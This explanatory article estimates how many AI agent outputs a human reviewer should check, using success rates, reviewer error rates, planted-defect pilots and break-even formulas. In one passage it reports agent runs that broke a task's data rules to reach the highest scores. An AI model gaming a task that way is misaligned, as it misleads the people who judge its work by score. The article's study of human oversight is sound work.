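# How many AI agent attempts a human reviewer can afford to check

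## The problem and the quantities that decide it

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that gives it tools to read files, run commands, search and write. After some minutes or hours, it delivers an output such as a code change, a spreadsheet or a legal memo. An *attempt* is one complete run, ending in an output that a person can accept or reject. Attempts by the same agent at the same task differ, and often only some are correct. Running the agent several times raises the chance that at least one output is correct, but a person still has to find it, and that person's time usually costs far more than the machine's. How many attempts are worth reviewing depends on how often the agent succeeds, how long a review takes, how often the reviewer errs, and how much an undetected mistake costs later.

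### Why identical runs give different results

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and normally draws each token at random from a range of likely ones. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature zero the model should always take the most likely token, so two runs should match, but in practice they don't. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) attributes the remaining variation to floating-point rounding, to the way servers split and batch their calculations, and to the agent's environment, where tools may respond differently or at different speeds.

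Small differences grow because an agent builds on its own earlier steps. One changed token can lead it to open a different file, and what it reads there affects its later steps. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automated tests. They found that runs often diverged within the first few percent of tokens and then followed different solution strategies. One of their agents solved an average of 34.4% of the issues per attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of them at least once, but only 15.5% all five times.

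Averages over hundreds of issues don't show how much results can vary on a single task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) tested six pairings of agent program and model on one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each pairing 52 times. Results varied more between runs of a typical pairing than between the six pairings' averages, so for a user with only one run, luck mattered at least as much as the choice of pairing.

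### Why another run is cheap and a review is expensive

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven agents on finding and repairing security holes in real codebases. Each agent's average cost per attempt was less than $4. The most successful agent cost $1.85 per attempt and the cheapest $0.04. Nobody has to watch while an agent works, and several attempts can run at the same time.

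Another attempt is cheap when the work consists of reading and writing, but it costs much more when each attempt needs its own experiments. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent more than $10,000 on runs in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents had continuous use of expensive processors, and their experiments made up around 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs.

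For professional office work, the best available comparison of the three costs comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations. On its 220 public tasks, an expert took an average of 404 minutes to do the work by hand, at a cost of $361, and 109 minutes to judge a model's output, at a cost of $86. The paper's speed and cost ratios for GPT-5, a 2025 model, imply that a run took about four and a half minutes and cost less than a dollar. A review therefore cost roughly a hundred times as much as the attempt itself. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) concludes that if an expert reviews every output, GPT-5 could make this work at most 3.6 times faster, even if it never made a mistake.

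Review takes this long because the reviewer has to understand work they did not produce. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 59% rated understanding and reviewing code they had not written as very or extremely demanding, 51% found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce. The respondents came from social media and a paid survey panel, so the percentages are a rough guide to developers in general. Review also takes up the author's time. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a figure from Google, where the author of an average code change spends about 60 minutes getting it from the start of review to submission.

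A second attempt at the same task may take less time to review than the first, because the reviewer already knows the requirements and the source material. Patwardhan and colleagues expect this. But attempts that follow different strategies still need separate reading, so a constant review time per attempt is a reasonable starting assumption.

### Finding one good output, and judging a batch

Someone with several attempts at one task needs only one good output and can discard the failures, so an agent that succeeds one time in three may be good enough. But an insurer whose agent has updated 2,000 claims cannot keep only the best one. It has to decide whether the whole batch contains few enough errors to use, or whether the agent's daily work can go out with only occasional inspection.

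An agent can suit one of these purposes but not the other. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. The model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 51.7% of single attempts, so a company that used its work unchecked would get nearly half its cases wrong. The model completed 89.35% of the tasks at least once in 20 tries, which is useful to someone who can recognise the success, but it completed only 10.93% every time.

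Retrying also works only if a rejected attempt leaves no lasting changes. Li and colleagues reset their simulated company's records before every attempt, which no live booking system offers. Many failed attempts in their tests changed those records and then ended normally, so rejecting them in real life would not have undone the harm. Repeated attempts therefore suit work that a person can inspect before it takes effect.

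Factories faced the batch problem a century ago. In the 1920s Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories, worked out how many items from a lot an inspector should test, and how many failures to tolerate, before passing the rest. During the Second World War the statistician Abraham Wald, at Columbia University, devised a test for military production in which inspectors check items one at a time and stop once the evidence is strong enough. More recent literature covers the search for one good output under the name *best-of-n*, which means producing n attempts and keeping the one that a scorer or reviewer prefers. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), an influential study of such repeated sampling, reports that a fairly weak model solved 15.9% of software issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. Automated tests identified the successes,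 so the extra 249 attempts took no reviewer time.

### The quantities and a running example

When no automated test can show whether an agent's attempt succeeded, six quantities determine how many attempts a person should check. The values on the right describe one invented task, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Symbol | Quantity | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Success rate: the probability that a single attempt is correct | 0.4 |
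| a | True acceptance rate: the probability that the reviewer accepts a correct attempt | 0.9 |
| b | False acceptance rate: the probability that the reviewer accepts a wrong attempt | 0.2 |
| H | By-hand time: what a person needs to do the task without the agent | 240 minutes |
| R | Review time: what a person needs to judge one attempt | 40 minutes |
| L | Cost of a wrong acceptance: the later loss, net of any time the attempt saved, in minutes of work | depends on the use |

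The example is illustrative but plausible. Its success rate is close to the 39.0% of comparisons in which GDPval's graders preferred GPT-5's output to a human expert's. Its review takes a sixth of the time needed to do the work by hand, compared with more than a quarter in GDPval.

L depends on where the output goes. A wrong figure in an internal draft may take ten minutes of a colleague's time, while in one of Lijo's worked cases a missed defect takes ten hours to undo. L is net of any time the attempt saved, because a wrong attempt can still have sound parts that shorten the repair. L is also an average over very unequal mistakes, so a few disasters can dominate it. When Patwardhan and colleagues had experts look again at GPT-5 outputs that had lost to a human's, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", but about 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic".

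The reviewer can err in two ways, and a and b measure them separately. (Medical testing uses "sensitivity" for a and "specificity" for 1 − b.) If the agent in the example makes 100 attempts, and 40 are correct, a typical outcome looks like this:

| | Correct attempt (40) | Wrong attempt (60) |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer accepts** | True acceptance, probability a: 36 attempts | False acceptance, probability b: 12 attempts |
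| **Reviewer rejects** | False rejection, probability 1 − a: 4 attempts | True rejection, probability 1 − b: 48 attempts |

A false rejection wastes time immediately, because the reviewer discards a good attempt and must check another or do the task by hand. A false acceptance ends the search and looks like a success, but it incurs L later. Estimates of what an agent saves often leave out L. For instance, the GDPval calculation treats the expert's verdict as final, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it omits the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

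Two studies give reason to take b seriously. Half the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they did not fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long. In the user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked an agent's recorded steps missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

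*Precision of acceptance* is the share of accepted attempts that are correct. In the example, the reviewer accepts 48 of the 100 attempts and 36 of those are correct, so precision is 75%. It stays at 75% if the same reviewer checks more attempts from the same agent. The remaining 25% is the share of accepted attempts that are wrong, which is easy to confuse with b, the share of wrong attempts that are accepted (20% here). Published figures mix the two. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a re-check of 30 agent runs that human annotators had marked as successful, of which 8 were failures by the paper's own criteria. The paper reports this 27% as a false positive rate, but it is 1 minus precision. The value of b is unknown because nobody counted the wrong runs that the annotators had correctly rejected.

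### What coverage measures

*Coverage* is the probability that at least one of n attempts is correct, whether or not anyone finds it. Benchmark papers usually call it pass@n or pass@k. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts run separately, all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and so

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.4 the probability of total failure shrinks by a factor of 0.6 with each further attempt:

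| Attempts (n) | Coverage | Chance that a blind pick is correct | Time to review all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 40% | 40 minutes |
| 2 | 64.0% | 40% | 80 minutes |
| 4 | 87.0% | 40% | 160 minutes |
| 8 | 98.3% | 40% | 320 minutes |

The formula needs the success rate on the task in question, because an average over many tasks gives far too high an answer. The best agent tested by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues succeeded on 67.1% of single attempts. Putting that average into the formula for four attempts gives 98.8%, but the agent actually solved 79.2% of tasks at least once in four attempts. Of the 250 tasks, it solved 132 on all four attempts and 52 on none, so retries could make a difference on only 66. In the extreme case, an agent that always solves half its tasks and never solves the other half has an average success rate of 50% and gains nothing from retries.

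The table's third column, which matters more, shows that picking one of the eight attempts at random gives a correct one 40% of the time, the same as running the agent once. Coverage of 98.3% means that at least one attempt is almost certainly correct, but it doesn't help identify which. Brown and colleagues measured this gap on mathematics problems. Increasing the number of samples per problem from 100 to 10,000 raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%. When majority voting and scoring models automatically chose a final answer from the same samples, the largest improvement in correct choices was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

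The attempt with the highest score can be the wrong one to keep. In the flight-delay experiment, 10 of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about which data the program could use, including the seven runs with the highest scores. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka got a reliable improvement from three attempts by rejecting any that broke the rules, then choosing the best of the rest.

A reviewer who reads the attempts can do better than a blind pick, but each attempt takes 40 minutes to read. Reading all eight takes 320 minutes, 80 more than doing the task by hand. At the example's error rates, the reviewer would accept an average of 3.84 of the eight attempts, including 0.96 wrong ones.

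## Measuring how often the agent succeeds and the reviewer errs

The running example assumes values for the agent's success rate and the reviewer's two acceptance rates. A team with a real agent has to estimate these rates, but can't do so from its ordinary records. A log of accepted work doesn't separate sound attempts from those whose defects nobody has noticed yet, and people rarely recheck whether rejected attempts were correct. The team can instead use a *pilot*, a small set of attempts whose correctness someone establishes independently of the reviewer.

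### Running a pilot

The team should draw the tasks at random from recent work, because tasks picked as suitable for an agent will probably give too high a success rate. The team finalizes the list before the first run and gives the agent the instructions and tools it will have in normal use.

The agent then makes several attempts at each task. Repeated attempts show how much the success rate differs between tasks, and so how much retrying can help, but they measure the average less precisely than the same number of attempts at different tasks. If two attempts at the same task have a correlation of ρ, then k attempts per task are equivalent to the total number of attempts divided by 1 + (k − 1)ρ independent attempts. In the security benchmark by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, where the best agent solved most tasks either every time or never, the published counts imply a ρ of 0.6 to 0.7.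 At 0.65, five attempts at each of 20 tasks are equivalent to about 28 independent attempts. If 40 of those 100 attempts are correct, the 95% interval for p runs from 24% to 58%. With one attempt at each of 100 different tasks, it would run from 31% to 50%. A team with a fixed budget therefore learns more about the average from many tasks with two or three attempts each than from fewer tasks with more attempts each.

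Someone other than the reviewer must then decide which attempts are correct. Lijo defines a defect as whatever the task's owner would send back, and calls for someone who doesn't know how the work was produced to audit it after it is finished. The auditor needs better evidence than the reviewer has, such as a solution made by hand, a longer set of tests or the original source documents. Otherwise the pilot only measures whether two reviewers agree. Some attempts will stay in dispute. Excluding them keeps the labels clean but overstates the reviewer's accuracy, because real work also includes doubtful attempts.

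Finally, the team mixes known-good and known-bad attempts into the reviewer's ordinary queue, unmarked and in random order. The reviewer's acceptance rate on the known-good attempts estimates a, and the rate on the known-bad attempts estimates b. The time spent gives R.

Planted items must look like the agent's normal output and carry the same label. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers one piece of student work each, with a wrong grade of 5 out of 10. A random half were told that the grade came from an AI system, and the rest were told that it came from a colleague. When the grade was too low, the teachers' own marks were 22% further from the fair mark if they had been told it came from AI. When it was too high, the label made no significant difference. Each teacher judged only one item, and its right and wrong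 answers were already marked, so the experiment measures the effect of the label but not a reviewer's usual error rate.

The agent's own failures make the best known-bad items, because the reviewer will meet more of the same kind. If the pilot yields too few, a team can invent defects, but these may not resemble the agent's real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. A set containing only inserted mistakes would have hidden that weakness. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so the benchmark gives no estimate of *a*. Nobody knows how closely its mix of errors resembles that in real papers.

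Past bugs are another source of data on how often a reviewer errs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 1,800 review tasks, built by taking bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, then tracing them to the code changes that introduced them. The best AI reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging the change, but only 64.2% of those they had found afterwards. So the measured catch rate differed by about 15 percentage points depending on the choice of bugs, and neither group includes bugs that people never found.

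### How uncertain the estimates are

Suppose that the reviewer accepts 10 of 50 planted bad items. The best estimate of b is 20%, but another 50 items would probably give a different count. Wilson's interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives the range of true rates that fit the result. For an accepted share x among n items, its 95% limits are

(x + 1.96²/2n ± 1.96 √(x(1 − x)/n + 1.96²/4n²)) / (1 + 1.96²/n).

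With x = 0.2 and n = 50, b lies between about 11% and 33%. Among 100 attempts in the running example, the reviewer accepts 36 correct ones. If b is 11%, the reviewer also accepts about 7 wrong ones, so 84% of accepted work is correct. If b is 33%, the reviewer accepts about 20 wrong ones, and the share of accepted work that is correct falls to 65%.

| Planted bad items | Accepted | 95% interval for b | Precision in the running example | Time to review the bad items |
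|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 8% to 42% | 59% to 88% | 13 hours |
| 50 | 10 | 11% to 33% | 65% to 84% | 33 hours |
| 200 | 40 | 15% to 26% | 70% to 80% | 133 hours |

The acceptance rate for known-good items, a, can be measured less exactly. If the reviewer accepts 45 of 50 of them, a lies between 79% and 96%, and precision varies only from 72% to 76% across that range. A team that can plant only a few items should therefore make most of them bad, as far as it can without changing how the reviewer works.

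A reviewer with a perfect test score may also still have a substantial error rate. Lijo uses the standard result that if k checks produce no failures, the true failure rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/k), or roughly 3/k, at 95% confidence. If a reviewer rejects all of 20 planted bad items, b could still be as high as 14%. The same calculation shows how many drafts a team must audit before it can stop checking an agent. In Lijo's example, checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than 0.85% of drafts are defective, and the team would have to audit 352 drafts without finding a defect to show that the agent has reached that level.

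These intervals cover only random sampling error. They don't account for wrong labels or for planted defects that are easier to spot than real ones. They also assume that the items are independent, and 50 defects inserted into the same five documents provide less information than 50 independent ones.

Reviewing 50 good and 50 bad items at 40 minutes each takes 67 hours, as long as doing about 17 of the tasks by hand, and that excludes the auditor's time. That is too much time for a one-off task. For work that recurs every week, a team can spread the pilot over its normal reviews and have someone audit a random share of accepted and rejected attempts afterwards.

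### Maintainers and patches already merged

In March 2026 METR published a study of how professional reviewers judge work that had already passed a test. It recruited four active maintainers (the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project), two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed code changes) that five AI models from 2024 and 2025 had written for issues in SWE-bench Verified. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches for issues in the same benchmark, all of which the projects had merged.

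The maintainers knew that some patches came from people, but METR didn't tell them which. They worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each patch or asked for changes. They also reported how long they had spent, estimated how close the patch was to one they would merge, and gave a reason for any rejection.

The maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches. To allow for this strictness, METR divided every approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval scored 50%. The models' adjusted scores were still about 24 percentage points lower than their scores on the benchmark's automated tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was about 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests. Maintainers rejected some patches over style or project standards, and others because they broke other code or failed to fix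 the issue. A pilot can therefore give two very different values of p for the same attempts, depending on whether "correct" means that the tests pass or that the owner would use the result.

The 68% approval rate doesn't establish that maintainers wrongly reject 32% of correct work, partly because the sample is small. If the maintainers approved 32 of the 47 patches, the 95% interval for the approval rate runs from 54% to 80%. METR's adjusted scores don't account for this uncertainty.

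The true rate of false rejection is probably lower than 32%, because asking for changes is milder than discarding an attempt. The maintainers judged the human patches to be 90% of the way to mergeable on average, and about 85% of the patches to be at least 80% of the way there. If they had discarded only the patches below 80%, they would have lost about 15%. They were also applying today's standards to old code, without their usual automated checks.

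A project's decision to merge a patch also doesn't prove that the patch was correct. If a share g of the merged patches were correct, the expected approval rate would be ga + (1 − g)b. Suppose that a tenth were faulty and that the maintainers accepted 20% of faulty patches. An approval rate of 68% would then imply that they accepted 73% of correct patches. The study directly measures how often a second maintainer agrees with the first decision, and capable judges can disagree about the same work, as GDPval's expert graders did.

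Other features of the study would tend to raise the approval rate. The maintainers may have recognised patches from their own projects. METR told them that the patches had passed automated tests, and asked them to overlook missing tests, which they would normally require. The 68% is best read as the approval rate for good work under a strict professional standard, and it is a reason not to assume that a is close to 100%.

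The study provides much less evidence about b. The maintainers reviewed 31 AI patches that had failed the automated tests, covering 27 issues, and they approved such a patch for only one issue. METR treats that case as a mistake by the tests, though it could equally be a mistake by the maintainer. The 31 patches came from a trial run and a later check, and METR didn't select them at random.

METR also checked whether maintainers became harsher or more lenient as they reviewed different patches for the same issue, which matters to anyone who reviews several attempts at one task. It found no sign of either, but its estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of six percentage points in the approval rate with each further round, or a rise of nine.

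### Defects that pass the tests

To measure b, an experimenter has to know where the defects are. In *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues planted defects in a coding agent's output. Thirty-six programmers each used the agent to write six short Python functions. In two of the tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a visible defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks missed. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functionality.

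One silent defect was in a billing function that had to add up approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancellations. The agent's version ignored refunds as well. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

The programmers resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of those they only did something general, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of these they didn't realise what it meant.

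Some programmers recognised a defect but failed to repair it, which matters less when a reviewer only has to accept or reject. If every recognised defect counts as a rejection, the programmers would have rejected 32 of the 71 and accepted 39, so b is about 55%. Dissanayake and colleagues don't report how often programmers wrongly objected to correct code, so their results give no value for a.

In 79% of the failures, the programmers rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so high confidence was not a reliable sign that the code was correct. The time they spent was a better indicator. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. But the longer time includes repairing the code, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have found the missed defects.

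In the same study, vigilance also seemed to fade quickly. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, the programmers resolved 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, and across all the tasks, defects were caught about as often after a visible failure as before one (40% against 39%). Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. A team could test it with little extra work by recording the order in which its reviewers see planted items.

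These figures may not carry over to a working reviewer. The tasks were short, the participants were mostly intermediate programmers, and at least one said the stakes felt too low for careful checking. The results also depended heavily on the choice of defects, with 8% resolved in one task and 75% in another. Skill mattered too. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The experiment is good evidence that people can check actively, feel sure, and still miss a defect, but its 39% figure is specific to these six tasks.

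A second experiment, reported in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), measured both kinds of error. In it, 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions about small functions. An assertion is a line of code stating what must be true of a function's result, and half of these were wrong. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the wrong ones, and were equally confident about both, so a is 74% and b is 51%. With these error rates, only 49% of the attempts a reviewer accepted from the running example's agent would be correct, little better than the 40% from picking an attempt at random.

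This task involved no repair, so the times are easier to interpret. Programmers who correctly rejected a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted it took 97. Adding a written explanation of the assertion didn't improve their accuracy. An explanation that left out part of what the assertion required made them less accurate than a full explanation did, and more confident than they were with no explanation. The agent's summaries and comments can change the reviewer's error rates, so a pilot should include the same ones the agent normally supplies.

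The reviewer in the running example accepts 20% of wrong work, and so is considerably more careful than the people in either experiment. That rate may be realistic for someone who knows the project and spends 40 minutes on a review rather than two minutes, but a pilot is needed to check it.

### When errors become rare

Errors were common in both experiments, but a reviewer who works with a highly reliable agent rarely sees them. Psychologists have long known that people are more likely to miss things they rarely see, which they call the low-prevalence effect. Most of the evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30%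 when only 1% did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could still tell them from other items about as well, but they demanded more evidence before reporting one. The effect was not reliably smaller in professional searchers, such as radiologists and security officers, than in novices.

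For a reviewer, the "target" is a wrong attempt, and reporting it means rejecting the attempt. A reviewer who demands more evidence before rejecting will accept more wrong attempts and more correct ones, so both b and a rise. The standard model of such decisions assumes that each attempt gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of a fault. The amounts follow the same bell curve for correct and wrong attempts, except that the average is higher for wrong ones. The reviewer rejects an attempt if the evidence exceeds a threshold. With the running example's error rates, the two averages are 2.1 standard deviations apart. If the threshold rises by half a standard deviation, a goes from 90% to 96% and b from 20% to 37%. Among 1,000 attempts by an agent that is right 95% of the time, the reviewer would then accept about 18 of the 50 wrong ones instead of 10.

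The half-step is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the shift for people who spend 40 minutes reading an agent's work. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people got feedback after every item, but reviewers seldom learn at once whether they were right. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people shift the other way and start to count milder cases as targets once clear ones become scarce. The meta-analysis is also limited because it could use fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons and because smaller studies tended to report larger effects.

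Review has something in common with the task in *No stone unturned*, a 2026 study in which people rotated virtual cubes to find a letter on one of their sides. They missed more targets when targets were rare but didn't give up any sooner, whereas people in ordinary visual search usually stop looking earlier when they expect few targets. If agent review resembles the cube task, a stable review time doesn't prove that the reviewer is still catching as much. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to drifting attention.

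An experiment gives more direct evidence that expectations matter, though for AI reviewers rather than people. Lijo had a model check briefs containing nine figures each. When its instructions gave a tenth of the drafter's true error rate, the model checked seven fewer figures than when they gave the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs rather than none.

The pilot is harder to run when bad attempts are rare. In the running example, 60% of attempts are wrong, so the reviewer normally sees many bad ones. If the agent were right 95% of the time, the reviewer would have to spend 667 hours judging 1,000 ordinary attempts to see 50 bad ones. Adding planted bad attempts saves that time, but it also makes errors more common, which changes the reviewer behaviour that the pilot is meant to measure.

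Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) observed this directly in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. They asked 102 students to find a T among Ls, with a target in 10% of displays. The students found more of these targets when the researchers added displays with planted targets and gave feedback on them. Later experiments with two kinds of target suggested that the added displays helped by making targets seem more common, and that they helped mainly with targets resembling the planted ones. For a reliable agent, then, a pilot with many planted errors probably gives too low a value of b, especially for kinds of error that nobody planted.

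The same effect is a reason to leave a few planted errors in the queue permanently. Airports do something similar with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags, tells the screener afterwards, and records each screener's performance. The evidence that this improves detection is mixed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped searchers find rare ones but also raised false alarms, whereas Becker and colleagues saw no such rise. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known cases did no better than having two people read each image. For a team reviewing agents, the record of b over time may be more useful than any gain in alertness.

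### Tired reviewers and agents that change

Planted items can also show whether a reviewer gets worse during the day, which published research on AI output has barely measured. In a trial run, Kaufman and Murali found that people began to lose attention after ten assertions, so they limited their main study to ten, which took 45 to 60 minutes. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports that AI help with understanding code increased programmers' workload at every code size and level of experience, because they had to follow both the code and the assistant. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews reports of "approval fatigue", in which people who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. None of the three gives an error rate for the sixth hour of reviewing. A small pilot won't give a reliable one either, because a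 reviewer who accepts three of 25 planted errors in the morning and seven of 25 in the afternoon may be tired or just unlucky.

A pilot's results go out of date when the agent changes, and reviewers can't be relied on to notice. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, gave 48 physicians and final-year medical students 40 heart recordings to classify with the help of an AI system. The system's accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, then 50%, then zero. The participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Half of them had to give their own answer before seeing the system's. Their unaided accuracy stayed steady, but they still abandoned correct answers after seeing the system's.

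Afterwards, only 12.5% of the participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% said so when asked directly about changes. The system's reliability collapsed faster and more completely than in most real failures, and classifying a heart sound is much simpler than reviewing an agent's work. But most participants missed the decline even though they had listened to every recording themselves, so a team should repeat at least a small pilot whenever its agent gets a new model, new tools or a new kind of task.

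## When another review beats doing the task by hand

Suppose for now that the reviewer never makes a mistake, so a is 100% and b is zero, and that we know the agent's true success rate from a pilot. The reviewer has just rejected an attempt and can either check another or do the task by hand.

### The break-even success rate

Another attempt costs R minutes of review, plus the cost of the run, written here as M and converted into minutes of the reviewer's time. With probability p the attempt is correct and saves the H minutes of manual work. Otherwise the reviewer faces the same choice again, R + M minutes later. The attempt is worth reviewing when the average saving exceeds the cost:

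pH > R + M.

A run usually costs so little that M hardly matters, so another review is worthwhile when p exceeds about R/H. In the running example, R/H is 40/240, or one in six. The agent succeeds 40% of the time, so a 40-minute review saves an average of 96 minutes of work by hand, a net gain of 56.

The rule doesn't include time already spent on reviews. A reviewer who has rejected three attempts can't recover those 120 minutes, and still has to choose between 240 minutes of manual work and a 40-minute review with a 40% chance of success. If p stays the same, anyone who was right to check the first attempt is right to keep checking until one succeeds. In practice, the main reason to stop is that repeated failures suggest p is lower on this task than on others.

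Deciding whether to review another attempt can require a much less precise estimate of p than forecasting the savings does. The 20-task pilot described earlier only narrowed p to between 24% and 58%, but that whole range is above the one-in-six threshold.

A team can convert the cost of a run into minutes by dividing it by the price of a minute of the reviewer's time. In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues price an expert's time at about 90 cents a minute. At that price, a $2 run is equivalent to about two more minutes of the reviewer's time, which raises the example's break-even rate from 16.7% to 17.6%. The example's agent would be worth checking until a run cost about $50, though an agent that runs its own experiments may well cost more.

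The time a reviewer spends waiting for a run can matter more than the money spent on it. An hour-long run takes none of the reviewer's time if they do other work meanwhile. If they sit and wait for it, M is 60 minutes and the break-even rate rises to 42%, slightly more than the example's agent achieves.

### Expected time with a limit on attempts

Suppose the reviewer decides to check up to n attempts and then do the task by hand if all of them fail. The first review always takes place. The second takes place only if the first attempt was wrong, which has probability 1 − p, and the third only if the first two were wrong, with probability (1 − p)². Manual work follows with probability (1 − p)^n. If runs cost nothing, the average total time is

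T = R[1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)^(n−1)] + (1 − p)^n H.

The sum in square brackets equals (1 − (1 − p)^n)/p, so the formula can also be written as

T = R/p + (1 − p)^n (H − R/p).

R/p is the average time needed to find a correct attempt if the reviewer never gives up, which is 100 minutes in the example. The other term is the average extra time from giving up after n attempts and working by hand. It starts at 140 minutes and is multiplied by 0.6 with each further attempt allowed. If H is smaller than R/p, this term is negative, and each further attempt raises the average time. Another review therefore saves time on average only when H > R/p, which is equivalent to the break-even rule pH > R.

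| Attempts allowed (n) | Average total time | Saved by allowing the last one | Chance of still doing the task by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 minutes | – | 100% |
| 1 | 184 minutes | 56 minutes | 60% |
| 2 | 150 minutes | 34 minutes | 36% |
| 3 | 130 minutes | 20 minutes | 22% |
| 4 | 118 minutes | 12 minutes | 13% |
| No limit | 100 minutes | – | 0% |

The savings in the third column shrink because the reviewer is less and less likely to need the later attempts. A reviewer who does reach the fourth attempt still saves 56 minutes on average by checking it.

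An agent only slightly above break-even saves very little time. With a success rate of 20%, one attempt lowers the average from 240 minutes to 232, and even unlimited retries only lower it to 200. Below break-even, each further attempt raises the average. At 10%, it is 256 minutes with one attempt, 283 with three and 400 with no limit. At 80%, the average is 88 minutes with one attempt and 58 with two, and a third would save very little more.

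Some tasks take much longer than these averages. With a limit of three attempts, the reviewer has a 40% chance of finishing in 40 minutes and a 22% chance of spending 360 minutes, which is 50% longer than doing the task by hand from the start. With no limit, the search takes longer than 240 minutes in about 5% of cases. A reviewer with a firm deadline has to reserve 240 minutes for manual work, so if the task is due in 300 minutes, they have time for only one review, even though allowing more would lower the average time.

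### Reading attempts one at a time or all together

The formula assumes that the reviewer stops at the first correct attempt. With four attempts available, reading them one at a time until one is correct takes 87 minutes on average, while reading all four takes 160. Either way, the reviewer finds a correct attempt 87% of the time. If the reviewer does the task by hand when all four are wrong, the averages rise to 118 and 191 minutes. Reading all four is therefore slower than checking one attempt and doing the task by hand if it is wrong, which takes 184 minutes on average.

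If the reviewer reads every attempt, two attempts take the least time in the example, an average of 166 minutes. A third always adds 40 minutes of reading but saves an average of 35 minutes across all tasks, because it helps only when the first two are wrong and the third is right.

The agent can still make all four runs at once. The reviewer can then check the results one at a time and stop at the first good one. This wastes a few dollars on unread runs, but the reviewer doesn't have to wait between reviews.

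It can be worth reading past the first correct attempt when correct attempts differ in quality. Suppose each correct attempt has some extra value, equally likely to be anything from zero to V minutes of work. If the attempt in hand has no extra value and the next has a 0.4 chance of being correct, reading the next one gains the reviewer an average of 0.4 × V/2 minutes. This exceeds the 40 minutes of review only if V is more than 200. Further reading may therefore be justified for a bid for a large contract, but not when attempts differ only slightly in polish.

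Even then, a reviewer who can score each attempt separately should read them one at a time. If V is 800 minutes, the best rule is to stop at the first correct attempt worth at least 400 minutes, because another review would then take more time than its expected improvement is worth. The reviewer would read five attempts on average, but sometimes only one.

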